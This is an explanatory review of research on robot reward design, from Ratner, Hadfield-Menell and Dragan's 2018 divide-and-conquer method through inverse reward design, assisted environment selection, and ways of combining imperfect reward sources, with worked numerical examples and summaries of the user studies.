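# Designing a robot's reward one environment at a time: what followed from Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018)

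## What did the 2018 paper propose, and what did it find?

A reward function is a rule that scores a robot's behaviour. The robot looks for the behaviour with the highest score, either by planning in a model of its surroundings or by reinforcement learning, which improves behaviour through trial and error. Engineers usually build the rule by giving weights to features, which are measured quantities such as the distance between the robot's hand and a person. Reward design means choosing the weights so that the highest-scoring behaviour is the one the engineer wants.

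A robot's designer normally picks some training environments and looks for a single reward function that works in all of them, hoping it will also work in new ones. An environment is one setting in which the robot acts, such as one layout of table, vase and person. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) called this approach joint design and proposed an alternative, independent design, in which the designer writes a separate reward function for each training environment and the robot infers one common reward from them. In the paper's user studies, people generally finished sooner with independent design, and the resulting rewards worked better in new environments, though the size of the advantage depended on how the problem was divided.

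### Why one reward for many environments is hard to tune

A robot arm working in a home must keep clear of fixed objects, give fragile ones more room, and stay a comfortable distance from people, especially their heads. Each requirement has a weight, and the relative weights determine the arm's path. Suppose the arm passes too close to a vase in one kitchen, so the designer raises the weight on avoiding the vase. That fixes the problem there, but in the next kitchen the arm swings towards somebody's head. Raising the weight on avoiding heads may undo the first fix. Ratner and colleagues describe this back-and-forth as typical of reward tuning, and each round requires another run of the planner or another test on hardware.

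A single environment is more forgiving. If a room contains no vase, the vase's weight can take any value without changing the arm's path there. Even for objects that are in the room, a range of weights often produces the same path. A reward that works in every room has to fall inside all of those ranges at once, and the overlap may be small. Independent design lets the designer aim at one range at a time. Ratner (2018), in *Cost Function Design for Planning in Robotic Systems*, pitched the same idea at a NASA workshop that October, with varied terrain and weather in place of household layouts. (A cost function is a reward function with the sign reversed.)

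The drawback of designing a reward separately for each environment is that the resulting reward functions disagree with one another. The robot still needs a single reward function for a room it has never seen, and it is not obvious how to derive one from five that conflict.

### Inverse reward design

The tool for combining them came from *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), in which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues asked what a robot should believe about its goal if it does not take its reward function literally. They separated the true reward, which captures what the designer wants and which the designer knows only implicitly, from the proxy reward, which the designer writes down. Inverse reward design infers the true reward from the proxy and from the environments the designer had in mind when writing it. Inverse reinforcement learning is a related method that infers a reward from demonstrations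 of behaviour instead of from a written reward.

The paper's running example is a robot that has to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The designer tests it only on dirt and grass, but it later encounters lava. The robot would have behaved identically in the tests whether its reward penalised lava heavily or not at all. The proxy reward's value for lava is therefore no evidence of what the designer wants, and the robot should keep both possibilities open.

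To make this precise, the 2017 paper models the designer as somebody who usually, but not always, picks a proxy that leads to good behaviour:

P(proxy | true reward, environment) ∝ exp(β × true reward of the behaviour the proxy produces)

The number β is the designer's rationality, or how reliably the designer picks rewards that produce good behaviour. At β = 0 the designer chooses at random, and when β is large the designer almost always chooses a proxy whose behaviour scores best under the true reward. The proxy's weights do not have to resemble the true ones, because only the behaviour they produce in that environment enters the formula.

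In an interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell gave a more practical example, in which a company that makes household robots builds a warehouse of mock living rooms and pays roboticists to adjust the incentives until the robot behaves well there. Inverse reward design is a principled account of how unsure the robot should be once it leaves the warehouse.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a small simulated grid, using programmed proxies and no human designers. The robot sampled many candidate true rewards and planned for the worst of them. It ended up in lava less often than a robot that followed the proxy literally. They conceded that this caution is indiscriminate, since the robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. They also noted that their rewards were linear (a weighted sum of features), that their model of designer error was simple, and that they had yet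 to run studies with people.

### How the 2018 method combines separate rewards

The 2017 work had used this model of the designer to make robots cautious in unfamiliar settings. Ratner and colleagues used it to save the designer effort. They also simplified it by assuming that the robot follows the best trajectory under its proxy, whereas the earlier model allowed for some randomness in the robot's behaviour.

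Write θ for the list of weights in a candidate true reward. Before seeing any proxy, the robot assigns each candidate a prior probability P(θ). It then receives N proxies, one per environment, and updates:

P(θ | all proxies and environments) ∝ P(θ) × P(proxy 1 | θ, environment 1) × … × P(proxy N | θ, environment N)

The result is the posterior, the probability of each possible true reward after seeing the proxies. Multiplying the terms is valid only if each proxy depends only on the true reward and its own environment. A designer who repeats the same mistake in every environment would violate this assumption.

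Each term in the product needs a normaliser, Z(θ), which adds up exp(β × true reward) over every proxy that the designer might have written. Without it, a candidate that scores all behaviour highly would look like a good explanation of any proxy. Dividing by Z(θ) corrects for this by comparing the designer's proxy with the alternatives. There are usually infinitely many alternatives, and the robot has to solve a planning problem to find out what behaviour each one produces, so Ratner and colleagues approximate Z(θ) with an average over a random sample of proxies. In his doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Hadfield-Menell points out that with this kind of approximation the robot needs to plan for each sampled proxy only once.

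The posterior is also too large to write out, so the method draws samples from it with the Metropolis algorithm. The algorithm starts from some set of weights and proposes a random change. It moves to the new weights if their posterior probability is higher. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior probability to the old. Over a long run, it visits each region roughly in proportion to the region's posterior probability. Because the algorithm uses only the ratio, any constant common to all candidates cancels. But Z(θ) differs from one candidate to the next, so the method has to estimate it.

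Finally, the robot plans in a new environment by maximising expected reward over the posterior. For linear rewards, this is equivalent to planning with the posterior's mean weights. This method is simple, but it ignores how uncertain each weight is, so the robot treats a weight it has barely learned about the same as one it knows precisely. The 2017 paper avoided this method for that reason, and Hadfield-Menell told Filan that, with a single proxy, planning with the mean differs little in practice from following the proxy literally. When several proxies conflict, however, the robot has no single reward to follow literally, and the mean combines them.

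### A worked example

Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a detour with a total penalty of 3 or by a shortcut over rough ground. The shortcut crosses two cells of gravel in environment 1 and two cells of mud in environment 2. The true penalty for each terrain is either 1 or 2 per cell, so there are four candidate rewards, which the robot initially treats as equally likely. The example uses β = 1.

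The designer writes (gravel 2, mud 1) for environment 1. The shortcut has a penalty of 4 under that proxy, so the robot takes the detour. The designer writes (gravel 1, mud 1) for environment 2. The shortcut now has a penalty of 2, and the robot takes it.

Of the four proxies the designer could have written, two lead to the detour and two to the shortcut. If gravel's true penalty is 2, the detour has a true reward of −3 and the shortcut −4. The first proxy leads to the detour, so its likelihood is e⁻³ / (2e⁻³ + 2e⁻⁴), or 0.366. If gravel's true penalty is 1, the shortcut's true reward is −2 and the likelihood is 0.134. The calculation for mud works the same way.

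| True penalties (gravel, mud) | Likelihood of proxy 1 | Likelihood of proxy 2 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 0.366 | 0.366 | 0.534 |
| (2, 2) | 0.366 | 0.134 | 0.197 |
| (1, 1) | 0.134 | 0.366 | 0.197 |
| (1, 2) | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.072 |

The posterior mean weights are about 1.73 for gravel and 1.27 for mud. They give the gravel shortcut a penalty of 3.46, which is more than the detour's, and the mud shortcut a penalty of 2.54, which is less than the detour's. So the robot picks the designer's route in both environments.

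Averaging the two proxies does worse. It gives penalties of 1.5 for gravel and 1 for mud, so the gravel shortcut has a total penalty of 3, the same as the detour. The problem is the second proxy's gravel value. The inference ignores this value because the designer wrote it for an environment without gravel, where it had no effect on behaviour. The average gives it as much weight as the first proxy's gravel value, which did.

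In the same example, setting β to 3 raises the probability of (2, 1) from 0.534 to 0.907. At β = 0 the robot learns nothing from the proxies, and all four candidates stay at 0.25.

### Two studies with people

Ratner and colleagues first tried the method on grid worlds with five kinds of terrain, though no environment contained all five. They recruited 30 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Every participant worked with the same five environments twice, once writing a reward for each one separately and once writing a single reward for all five. Participants set the weights with sliders.

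The researchers needed a known true reward to measure against, so they showed participants the path that a hidden true reward produces and asked them to design a reward that would reproduce it, rather than one that reflected their own preferences. They then measured regret on 100 randomly generated environments outside the training set. Regret is how much true reward the robot loses compared with the best possible behaviour.

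Independent design took significantly less time than joint design (p = .04) and led to significantly lower regret (p < .01). Participants also rated each process from 1 to 7 on six statements about speed, effort and frustration. The mean rating was 2.35 for joint design and 5.49 for independent design.

In independent design, people write a separate reward for each environment, and the robot treats those rewards as evidence about what they want instead of as instructions to follow literally. The inference alone could have produced the gain, so the researchers added an augmented joint baseline. It runs the same kind of inference on the single jointly designed reward, as though the designer had chosen that reward afresh in each environment, and the robot then plans with the mean of the posterior. The inference lowered the regret of joint design, but independent design still had lower regret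 (p < .001). This is better evidence that dividing the problem helps than the comparison with plain joint design, because both methods use inference and the remaining gain can be attributed to what people wrote.

The second study used a simulated seven-joint Jaco arm in household scenes with a table, a vase and a person. Sixty people set weights on four features: closeness to the person's head, to the torso and to the vase, and distance from the table. People again found independent design easier and took less time with it (p < .01). It also produced lower regret than both the plain and the augmented joint baselines (p < .0001 for each).

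Averaged over the two studies, independent design took 51.4% less time and produced 69.8% less regret than joint design, and its ease ratings were 84.6% higher. In the grid world study alone, the ease ratings were about 134% higher (5.49 against 2.35), so the difference in the arm study must have been much smaller.

### When the advantage shrinks

Both main studies used problems that suit a divided approach. Ratner and colleagues then varied the problem in three sensitivity studies, all in the grid world and each with 80 people. Across these studies, they reported average reductions of 25.7% in time and 43.6% in regret, well below the headline figures.

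One study varied how many rewards were feasible in each environment, meaning that they produced the desired path there. In the worked example, two of the four candidates are feasible in each environment, and only (2, 1) is feasible in both. Ratner and colleagues chose sets of five environments with either many or few feasible rewards, and with either a large or a small overlap in feasible rewards across environments. As expected, people working on one environment at a time finished faster when more rewards were feasible in each. The results only weakly supported the parallel prediction for joint design, that a larger overlap would save time (p = .11).

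Independent design still had lower regret overall, but the gain was significant only where many rewards fitted each environment. The gain was smaller where few did, plausibly for two reasons. An environment with few feasible rewards is hard to solve even by itself, so dividing the work no longer makes design easier. Such an environment is also more informative, because a reward that fits it is probably close to the true one, and regret was lower for these environments. Independent design is therefore most useful when each environment is easy to solve alone but a reward that fits them all is hard to find.

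Another study varied how many of the five terrains appeared in each environment. Independent design did better with three or four terrains, and the methods performed about the same with two or five. When every environment contains all five terrains, the designer has to balance every weight each time, so independent design doesn't divide the problem. With only two terrains, the trade-off is trivial under either method. The evidence is strongest for ease of use, where the advantage at three and four terrains remained significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The differences in time and regret did not, although the researchers' planned comparisons supported them.

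The last of the three varied the number of environments. Independent design still produced lower regret (p < .01) and was easier to use (p < .0001) across sets of 3, 5, 7 and 9. The time saving was significant only with 5. With 3 environments, joint design is not yet much of a burden, and with 7 or 9, independent design requires the designer to write that many separate rewards. The main grid study used five environments, so it measured the time saving at the most favourable size tested. Real projects often have very large sets of training environments, and the researchers left to future work the question of which ones to show the designer.

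The paper's two abstracts reflect some of this unevenness. In the preprint, Ratner and colleagues wrote that independent design "outperforms" the standard joint process. In the version for the proceedings of the conference Robotics: Science and Systems, they wrote that it "compares favorably" with that process, a milder claim that fits the sensitivity studies better. In both, they added that independent design works best when the problem splits into simpler parts.

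### What the experiments leave out

The most important limit, which the researchers acknowledged, is that participants saw the path they were supposed to produce. This made the comparison cleaner by removing differences of opinion about the task, but it also removed part of a working engineer's job, which is to decide what good behaviour looks like in each environment. An engineer may decide this inconsistently from one environment to the next. Ratner and colleagues said they planned to study independent design "in the wild".

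The order of the tasks is a smaller worry, because it is unlikely to explain the result alone. In the grid study, everyone did independent design first. The researchers note that practice should then have helped joint design, though tiredness could have hurt it. In the arm study, they balanced the order after a pilot showed strong learning effects, and independent design still did better.

The participants were also online workers moving sliders, and the arm existed only in simulation. More importantly, the researchers supplied the features, so participants didn't have to notice that distance to a person's head matters or that a terrain was missing from the list. The experiments therefore measure how well people set weights on a list that is already right, whereas in the lava example the list the designer had in mind was wrong.

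## Which later work built directly on it?

Few papers build directly on the 2018 method, and *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) develops it the furthest. It takes up the question of how to choose the few environments that a designer should see, which the 2018 paper left open. Ratner and colleagues tested sets of three to nine training environments, but a company developing a self-driving car may have recordings of several million miles of road, and nobody can write a reward for every scene in them. Both papers came from the same research group, and Dragan co-wrote both.

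### Letting the robot choose the next environment

Designers usually add an environment to the training set only after the robot has misbehaved in it, and some failures appear only once the robot is in use. In He and Dragan's method, Assisted Reward Design, the robot searches for troublesome environments during development. Each round has four steps:

1. The designer writes a proxy reward.
2. The robot updates its belief about the true reward.
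3. The robot samples some candidate environments and estimates how much it would learn from a proxy written for each.
4. The robot shows the designer the candidate with the highest estimate, and the next round begins.

For the second step, the robot uses a particle filter, which stores its belief as a collection of particles, each a complete set of reward weights. When a new proxy arrives, the robot scores each particle by how likely a designer with those true weights would be to write that proxy. It then draws a new collection from these particles in proportion to their scores, so high-scoring particles multiply and low-scoring ones disappear.

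The designer can work in either of two modes. In joint mode, each new proxy has to work in every environment so far. In independent mode, it has to work only in the newest one. The update rules differ accordingly:

Joint: new belief(θ) ∝ old belief(θ) × P(proxy | θ, all environments so far)

Independent: new belief(θ) ∝ old belief(θ) × P(proxy | θ, newest environment)

The independent rule is the 2018 formula applied one environment at a time. The joint rule assumes, less plausibly, that each proxy is independent of the earlier ones. That assumption fails when a designer revises the previous proxy, and the rule counts the first environment again in every round, so the robot may become more confident than the evidence justifies.

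### How the robot scores an environment

The real goal is a high true reward after deployment. The robot doesn't know which environments it will meet then, so He and Dragan substitute the goal of identifying the true reward, on the grounds that a robot that knew it exactly could plan well anywhere. They measure progress with entropy, H, which is zero when the robot is certain of one reward and grows as more rewards remain plausible. The information gain of a candidate environment M is the expected fall in entropy:

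gain(M) = H(θ | proxies so far) − E[H(θ | proxies so far, next proxy written for M)]

The designer hasn't written the next proxy yet, so the robot averages over the possibilities. It draws a possible true reward from its current belief, then a proxy that a designer with that reward might write for M. It then computes the entropy of the belief it would hold after seeing that proxy. If every reward produces the same path in M, the gain is zero.

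Averaging over the designer's possible mistakes takes a lot of computation, so He and Dragan instead set the next proxy equal to the sampled true reward, as if the designer were about to write a perfect one. They report that this works well in practice.

The earlier example with gravel and mud shows what the shortcut can change. Suppose the robot has seen only the first proxy, which the designer wrote for the gravel environment. It now gives a probability of 0.73 to gravel's true penalty being 2, and it still has no idea about mud. It can show the designer the mud environment next or repeat the gravel one. With β = 1, the gains in bits (one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss) are:

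| Next environment | Full formula | With the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Mud | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Gravel again | 0.127 | 0.186 |

The full formula favours mud, while the shortcut favours gravel. The shortcut ignores the designer's mistakes, so it overstates the chance that a second gravel proxy will agree with the first (0.73 instead of 0.61), and agreement would make the robot much more certain. The two versions disagree here because β = 1 describes a fairly unreliable designer. At β = 3, both favour mud by a wide margin.

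### The test with simulated designers

He and Dragan tried the method on a simplified driving task. A car has to merge into the leftmost lane of a three-lane highway with two traffic cones and two other vehicles moving at constant speed. The reward is a weighted sum of six features: deviation from a target speed, control effort, position relative to the target lane, closeness to other vehicles, closeness to obstacles, and distance outside the road's edges. The researchers varied where the vehicles and cones start to create about 274,000 development environments and 91,000 deployment environments.

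They first used programmed designers with a known true reward, which let them measure regret. They compared choosing the next environment by information gain with choosing it at random and with choosing the most difficult one, where the vehicles and cones were closest to the car. All three rules started from the same environment, and the appendix describes nine rounds of design.

Information gain led to lower regret than either alternative in both joint and independent mode (p < 0.05), across six random starting environments (the appendix mentions five random seeds). Planning with the mean of the robot's belief also beat following the designer's latest proxy.

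That last result depends partly on how the researchers set up the programmed designers. They had noticed that a proxy written for several environments quickly approaches the true reward, so they kept the proxies noisy by setting the designers' β to 0.1 divided by the number of environments. The robot's inference assumed a β of 1. With more reliable designers, the inference would have had less error to correct. The comparison between the three selection rules is more reliable, because all three used the same kind of designer.

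The researchers also checked whether the robot was likely to fail in the chosen environments. They divided the regret in each proposed environment by the average regret in deployment, and information gain produced the highest ratios. In one case, the car crashed on a fairly empty road with two other vehicles, a scene that looks easy by the distance measure. The difficulty rule tended to pick similar crowded scenes, which earlier rewards probably already handled.

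### The study with 14 robotics experts

He and Dragan then recruited 14 robotics experts from their own institution and ran the sessions over Zoom. The experts had ten minutes to learn the features, then designed rewards over four rounds, under three selection rules and three random seeds, which makes 36 designs. The researchers varied the order of the rules to balance out practice effects. They asked the experts to produce the driving they preferred, without showing them a target path.

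The researchers could not calculate regret without a known true reward, so they counted violations of seven criteria: driving too fast, driving too slowly, uncomfortable control, hitting a vehicle, hitting an obstacle, leaving the road, and entering the wrong lane while merging. Information gain led to the fewest violations on average in the deployment environments. He and Dragan give a significance level for the simulated comparison but none in their discussion of this one.

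The experts also watched how the car behaved under their latest reward in each proposed environment and rated it on a seven-point scale. By these ratings, information gain was better than the difficulty rule at finding environments where the current reward failed.

### Why violation counts miss subtle failures

If violations are easy to count, the robot could propose whichever environment produces the most of them. He and Dragan say this approach is common in industry but argue that it finds too narrow a range of failures. Each criterion is a yes-or-no test with a threshold, so a car that passes another vehicle with barely more than the minimum gap gets the same score as one that leaves plenty of room. In three of the environments that the experts rated most clearly as edge cases, the car narrowly avoided a collision without breaking any of the criteria. Tailgating also passes all seven tests.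 The criteria also err in the other direction, counting hard braking as uncomfortable even when there is an accident ahead.

Information gain favours environments where the rewards the robot still considers plausible lead to different behaviour, and it doesn't require a list of failures. A near miss is often such a case, because slightly more weight on distance makes the car leave a comfortable gap, while slightly less makes it crash. The designer's next proxy therefore gives the robot a lot of information about how much that distance matters.

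The same argument weakens the expert study's main measure. If violation counts miss tailgating and near misses, the reward with the fewest violations doesn't necessarily produce the best driving. The experts' ratings only partly make up for this, because they concern behaviour in the proposed environments and not in deployment.

### What this adds to the 2018 findings

The expert study eases one limit of the 2018 experiments, in which Ratner and colleagues asked people to reproduce a path they could see. The experts had to decide for themselves what good driving looked like. They were also more like working engineers than the online workers of 2018, although they came from the researchers' own institution. They still received a ready-made list of features, but the method lets a designer add a feature partway through. The robot then recomputes its belief from all the earlier proxies, with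 the extra weight included.

The study doesn't show whether independent design is easier for people than joint design. He and Dragan offer an independent mode partly because of the 2018 finding that independent design puts less burden on designers, but they don't retest that finding on people. They don't specify in the main text or the appendix which mode the experts used. The programmed designers worked in both modes, but their results can't show how much effort each mode would take a person.

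The two papers may even be in some tension. In the 2018 sensitivity studies, the most informative environments were also the hardest to design for, and independent design helped less there. A robot that looks for informative environments may choose many of these. Assisted Reward Design could therefore reduce the number of environments a designer has to see while making each one harder, and the simulated experiments did not measure that added difficulty.

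Both methods also assume that some single reward produces the right behaviour in every environment. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), a theoretical paper, shows that some tasks have a suitable reward in each environment but no single reward that suits all of them. For example, a designer might want the robot to cross a patch of gravel in dry weather and go around it in wet weather. If no feature records the weather, one set of weights cannot produce both behaviours. Independent design would still produce an answer, because the posterior always has a mean, but that answer would be a compromise between incompatible rewards.

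### Computing cost and other limits

To choose the next environment, the robot has to plan with every particle in every candidate environment. With 500 particles and 64 candidates, that is 32,000 planning problems per round. On a Google Cloud machine, He and Dragan did this in about four minutes because their simulator could plan many trajectories at once, about 158 per second. Planning them one at a time, at 2.57 per second, would take nearly three and a half hours. Their fast method plans with gradients, so it does not work for robots whose dynamics or rewards are not differentiable.

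Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse, because each planning problem becomes a training run when the robot learns its behaviour by trial and error. He and Dragan call the straightforward way of combining the method with reinforcement learning intractable, and leave open how to do it efficiently.

The 64 candidates are also a random sample of the 274,000 development environments. The robot can propose only scenes in that sample, and a type of scene that makes up one in a thousand environments has only about a 6% chance of appearing in it. The researchers suggest synthesising environments or searching continuously over their parameters instead. They offer no formal guarantee that the method will find edge cases. The robot also looks only one round ahead when it chooses a scene.

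Finally, the method needs realistic environments to draw from. He and Dragan call their distribution coarse because it includes scenes in which other vehicles drive into the cones. They say the method works best when the development set covers every situation the robot will meet after deployment. Otherwise, the robot may still fail in ways that no proposed environment revealed.

### Other papers that drew on the work

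Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) use the 2018 work for theory in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They cite it, alongside the original paper on inverse reward design, for the view that a written reward is only evidence of what a person wants. They also cite it for how a proxy reward maps to behaviour in its training environment.

They use this to build a general model of human feedback. The robot treats each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, and a grounding function translates each option into robot behaviour. When somebody switches a robot off, for example, the options are to intervene or do nothing, which translate into the robot stopping or carrying on. In every case, the person's choice is modelled the way inverse reward design models an imperfect designer. When somebody writes a reward, the options are all possible proxies.

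The 2018 method multiplies the evidence from several proxies. Jeon and colleagues extend this to any mixture of feedback types, with a separate β for each. An engineer could write rewards for three environments and correct the robot by hand in a fourth, and the robot could combine all four pieces of evidence. This requires the same independence assumption as the 2018 method. The framework doesn't address whether people find it easier to write one reward or several.

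Assisted Reward Design has its own follow-up, which is more loosely connected to the 2018 paper and does not cite it. In *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, He, Erickson and colleagues (2023) cite Assisted Reward Design as an example of active learning. They also search for failures before deployment, but they apply the idea to how people move instead of to reward design. They trained simulated people to move naturally while making a robot fail at scratching an itch. For the two robot policies they tested with people, the search found worse failures, at a similar level of naturalness, than eight novice users or an expert who was deliberately trying to break the robot.

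## What if the designer's rewards are wrong or incomplete?

Independent design assumes that a designer's mistakes in one environment are unrelated to mistakes in the next, and that the training environments contain everything that will matter later. Ratner and colleagues didn't test either assumption on its own. The closest evidence comes from two papers that build on inverse reward design, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) and *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021). Neither paper cites Ratner and colleagues, so applying their results to independent design is an inference.

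### Repeated mistakes look like separate evidence

Proxies can look different without conflicting, as the gravel and mud example showed. Proxies that agree because they contain the same mistake are a more serious problem.

Suppose gravel's true penalty is 2, but the designer wrongly thinks gravel is easy to cross and writes 1 in three similar gravel environments. With β = 1, each of these proxies multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong penalty by e, or about 2.7. Together they give odds of about 20 to 1 (e³), so the robot assigns the wrong penalty a 95% probability. If all three errors come from one false belief, they count as only one piece of evidence, and the robot should assign it 73%. In this illustration, k similar environments would multiply the odds by e^k.

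Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe an approximation in which the robot treats a proxy reward as if it had watched β demonstrations of the behaviour that the proxy produces. Three proxies with the same flaw therefore count as 3β demonstrations of the wrong route. The researchers acknowledged that their model implicitly treats errors as independent, and left systematic bias to future work.

The assumption is least plausible for the augmented joint baseline in the 2018 studies, because that baseline counts a single jointly designed reward once per environment. Some of independent design's advantage may therefore come from the baseline's overconfidence.

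More recent papers on combining feedback still differ on this point. *MAVRL* (2026) multiplies together one likelihood for each type of feedback, much as Jeon and colleagues proposed. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) instead allows for biased sources by giving each source its own distorted reward and limiting the total deviation of its answers from the ideal ones. But a blind spot that affects every answer equally adds to that total each time, so the limit would have to grow with the number of answers.

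### When two sources contradict each other

Krasheninnikov and colleagues give the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake. A method that relies on her words infers that she wants toast, while one that relies on her choices infers cake. At least one of them is confidently wrong, and the robot doesn't know which.

Multiplying likelihoods works badly here because every candidate reward has a very low likelihood under at least one source. Suppose one source gives reward A a likelihood of 0.9, B 0.0001 and C 0.05, and the other swaps the values for A and B. The products are 0.00009 for A and B and 0.0025 for C, so C gets 93% of the probability although neither source gave it the highest likelihood. This result is right if both models of the evidence are accurate, but if one is wrong, the robot puts most of its probability on a reward that has little support.

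Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the robot to become less certain instead. They list four properties that a combined distribution over rewards should have:

- It should include every reward that takes each of its weights from one of the two sources, because each source may have got different weights wrong.
- It should include the trade-offs in between. If one source cares mostly about a flight's price and the other about its duration, the robot should also consider flights that are moderately cheap and moderately fast, and ask before booking.
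- If both sources lead to the same behaviour, most rewards in the distribution should lead to it too.
- The behaviours that the two sources produce should be about equally common.

Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, mixes behaviours instead of weights. It draws a random proportion, say 30%, and simulates a set of trajectories in which about 30% come from a robot following one reward and the rest from a robot following the other. It then runs inverse reinforcement learning on the whole set, as if one person had demonstrated all of it, to get one candidate reward. Repeating this with new proportions produces a distribution over rewards.

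Mixing weights directly can lead to behaviour that neither original reward supports. In one of the paper's examples, a robot following either reward ends up in a state where a third feature equals 1, but a robot following their average chooses a state where that feature is 0. With Multitask Inverse Reward Design, the expected feature totals for every candidate lie between those of the two original rewards. This guarantees that whichever candidate the robot follows, its expected true reward is at least as high as it would be under the worse of the two originals. The guarantee assumes that the robot plans with the same slight randomness that the inference uses.

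This guarantee is modest, since both original rewards may be bad. It also doesn't carry over to independent design, because it covers a robot that follows a single candidate, and Ratner and colleagues' robot plans with the mean of all the weights. The method also applies both rewards in the same environment, but a proxy from independent design is only meaningful in the environment it was written for.

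### Caution against informativeness in a toy kitchen

Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared seven ways of combining rewards in a small simulated kitchen. The robot can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast, but it cannot undo any of these steps. Its planner avoids actions that would rule out outcomes that may later prove valuable.

In one test, the first reward gave 3 for cake, 0 for toast and 1 for pasta, and the second swapped the values for cake and toast. If individual weights may be wrong, the true values could be 0 for cake and toast and 1 for pasta, so the robot should save the flour in case the person wants pasta. If the rewards are reliable guides to behaviour, the person wants cake or toast, and the robot should make dough. Multitask Inverse Reward Design made dough, while a variant that also simulates rewards with mixed weights saved the flour. No method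 can do both, so an engineer has to decide which kind of error is more likely.

A robot can be too cautious even when the sources agree. In another test, both rewards favoured cake, one with a weight of about 0.1 and the other with a weight of about 1. A standard Bayesian method, which assumes that each source reports the true weights plus random noise, still put the chance that cake was bad at about 22%, and the robot didn't bake one.

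### Asking about behaviour the designer would not choose

A reward can also produce the right behaviour in training and still be incomplete. Mindermann and colleagues give the example of a flight-booking assistant whose designer would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She starts by penalising only price, and the assistant picks a $6 flight. She then adds a penalty for stops, and it picks the $7 non-stop flight she wanted. She thinks the reward is finished, but she has forgotten to penalise overnight flights, and the assistant later books one.

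Inverse reward design cannot recover the missing preference, because the final reward shows only which flight she liked best. Active Inverse Reward Design asks her to choose between two rewards that both ignore stops, one leading to the $6 flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is the best on offer, but choosing the second reward shows that she cares more about avoiding an overnight flight than about saving $2.

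Comparisons like this can reveal much more than a single best choice. If there are five candidate rewards and the designer never makes a mistake, naming the best one has only 5 possible outcomes, while comparing them in pairs can produce any of 120 full rankings.

The designer either chooses from a small set of rewards or tunes a few weights while the others stay fixed. Either way, the robot selects the question with the highest expected information gain, the measure that Assisted Reward Design later used to choose environments. The researchers tested this with simulated designers on a flight-booking task and a navigation task, each with 20 features. Even randomly chosen small sets led to lower regret than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions, although larger sets did better at first. Regret fell further when the robot chose the questions by expected information gain.

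The simulated designers had a β of 0.5, and the inference assumed the same value, so these tests don't show what happens when the robot misjudges its designer. In one experiment, the robot wrongly assumed that the reward was a simple weighted sum of features, when it actually depended on combinations of them. The robot became confident but still had high regret. When the inference allowed for combinations, questions about simple weighted sums were enough to learn the more complicated reward.

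Independent design could uncover the missing flight preference in another way. If the designer also wrote a reward for an environment without the $7 flight, she would have to choose between the other two flights. Designing rewards for several environments can therefore reveal preferences that a single environment would not, as long as the environments differ in relevant ways.

Neither approach can learn the weight of a feature that never appears in training, such as lava in the 2017 paper's example, so the robot keeps its prior over that weight. If the prior is centred on zero, a robot that plans with the mean weight will treat lava as harmless.

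### Answering the same question in several environments

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) extended the method from single environments to batches. The robot selects one set of candidate rewards for the whole batch, and a person picks the best candidate for each environment. The robot updates its belief after each answer and carries that belief into the next batch.

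Liampas also tried asking for one answer for the whole batch of environments, based on a measure such as total reward across them. The robot's belief then failed to settle on a single reward. A candidate may do best in one environment and worst in another, so an overall answer is ambiguous. This somewhat supports the idea behind independent design, although the answers came from a program that knew the true reward, and choosing from a short list is easier than writing a reward.

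In a 12 × 12 grid, the batch version identified the true reward after 10 to 30 answers, depending on the size and number of batches. The single-environment version came close to the best possible performance after about 50 answers but never fully identified the reward. Liampas selected questions with a method that needed less computation than the best methods in the original paper. When each new batch introduced features that the robot hadn't seen before, it needed about 40 answers. The robot can therefore learn about lava once lava appears in a batch, but it still has to act sensibly before then.

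### What cautious planning gains and costs

A robot that plans with the posterior mean ignores its uncertainty about the reward. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this with a grid in which the robot knows the reward of every tile except one, which lies on the shortest route to its goal. If the robot plans with the mean, it crosses the tile, because it expects a total reward of 8.0 that way and 5.2 by going around. Subtracting two standard deviations from the mean lowers its estimate for crossing to 2.7, so it goes around.

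Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several cautious rules are versions of one formula. They work on language models trained with human feedback, but the formula applies to any uncertain reward:

cautious score = −τ × log(average of exp(−reward / τ))

The average runs over the rewards the robot considers possible, and τ sets the degree of caution. The score approaches the mean as τ grows and the worst case as τ approaches zero. If the possible rewards follow a bell curve, the score is the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ.

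In the gravel and mud example, caution can lower the robot's reward. Given the designer's two proxies, the robot assigns a probability of 0.73 to a mud penalty of 1 and 0.27 to a penalty of 2. The mud shortcut therefore has a reward of −2 or −4, while the detour always has a reward of −3.

| Planning rule | Score of the mud shortcut | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | −2.54 | Shortcut |
| τ = 2 | −2.76 | Shortcut |
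| τ = 0.5 | −3.37 | Detour |
| Worst case | −4.00 | Detour |

The two more cautious robots refuse a shortcut that the designer's own proxy favored. Caution may also fail where the robot needs it. After the three mistaken gravel proxies described earlier, the gravel shortcut scores −2.63 at τ = 0.5, so the robot takes it, although its true reward is −4. The repeated mistake has removed most of the uncertainty that would have made the robot careful. Only a robot using the worst-case rule still avoids the shortcut. Hahami and colleagues point out more generally that a cautious score is only as informative as the distribution it is computed from. They also note an earlier finding that reward models trained for the same task can share failures.

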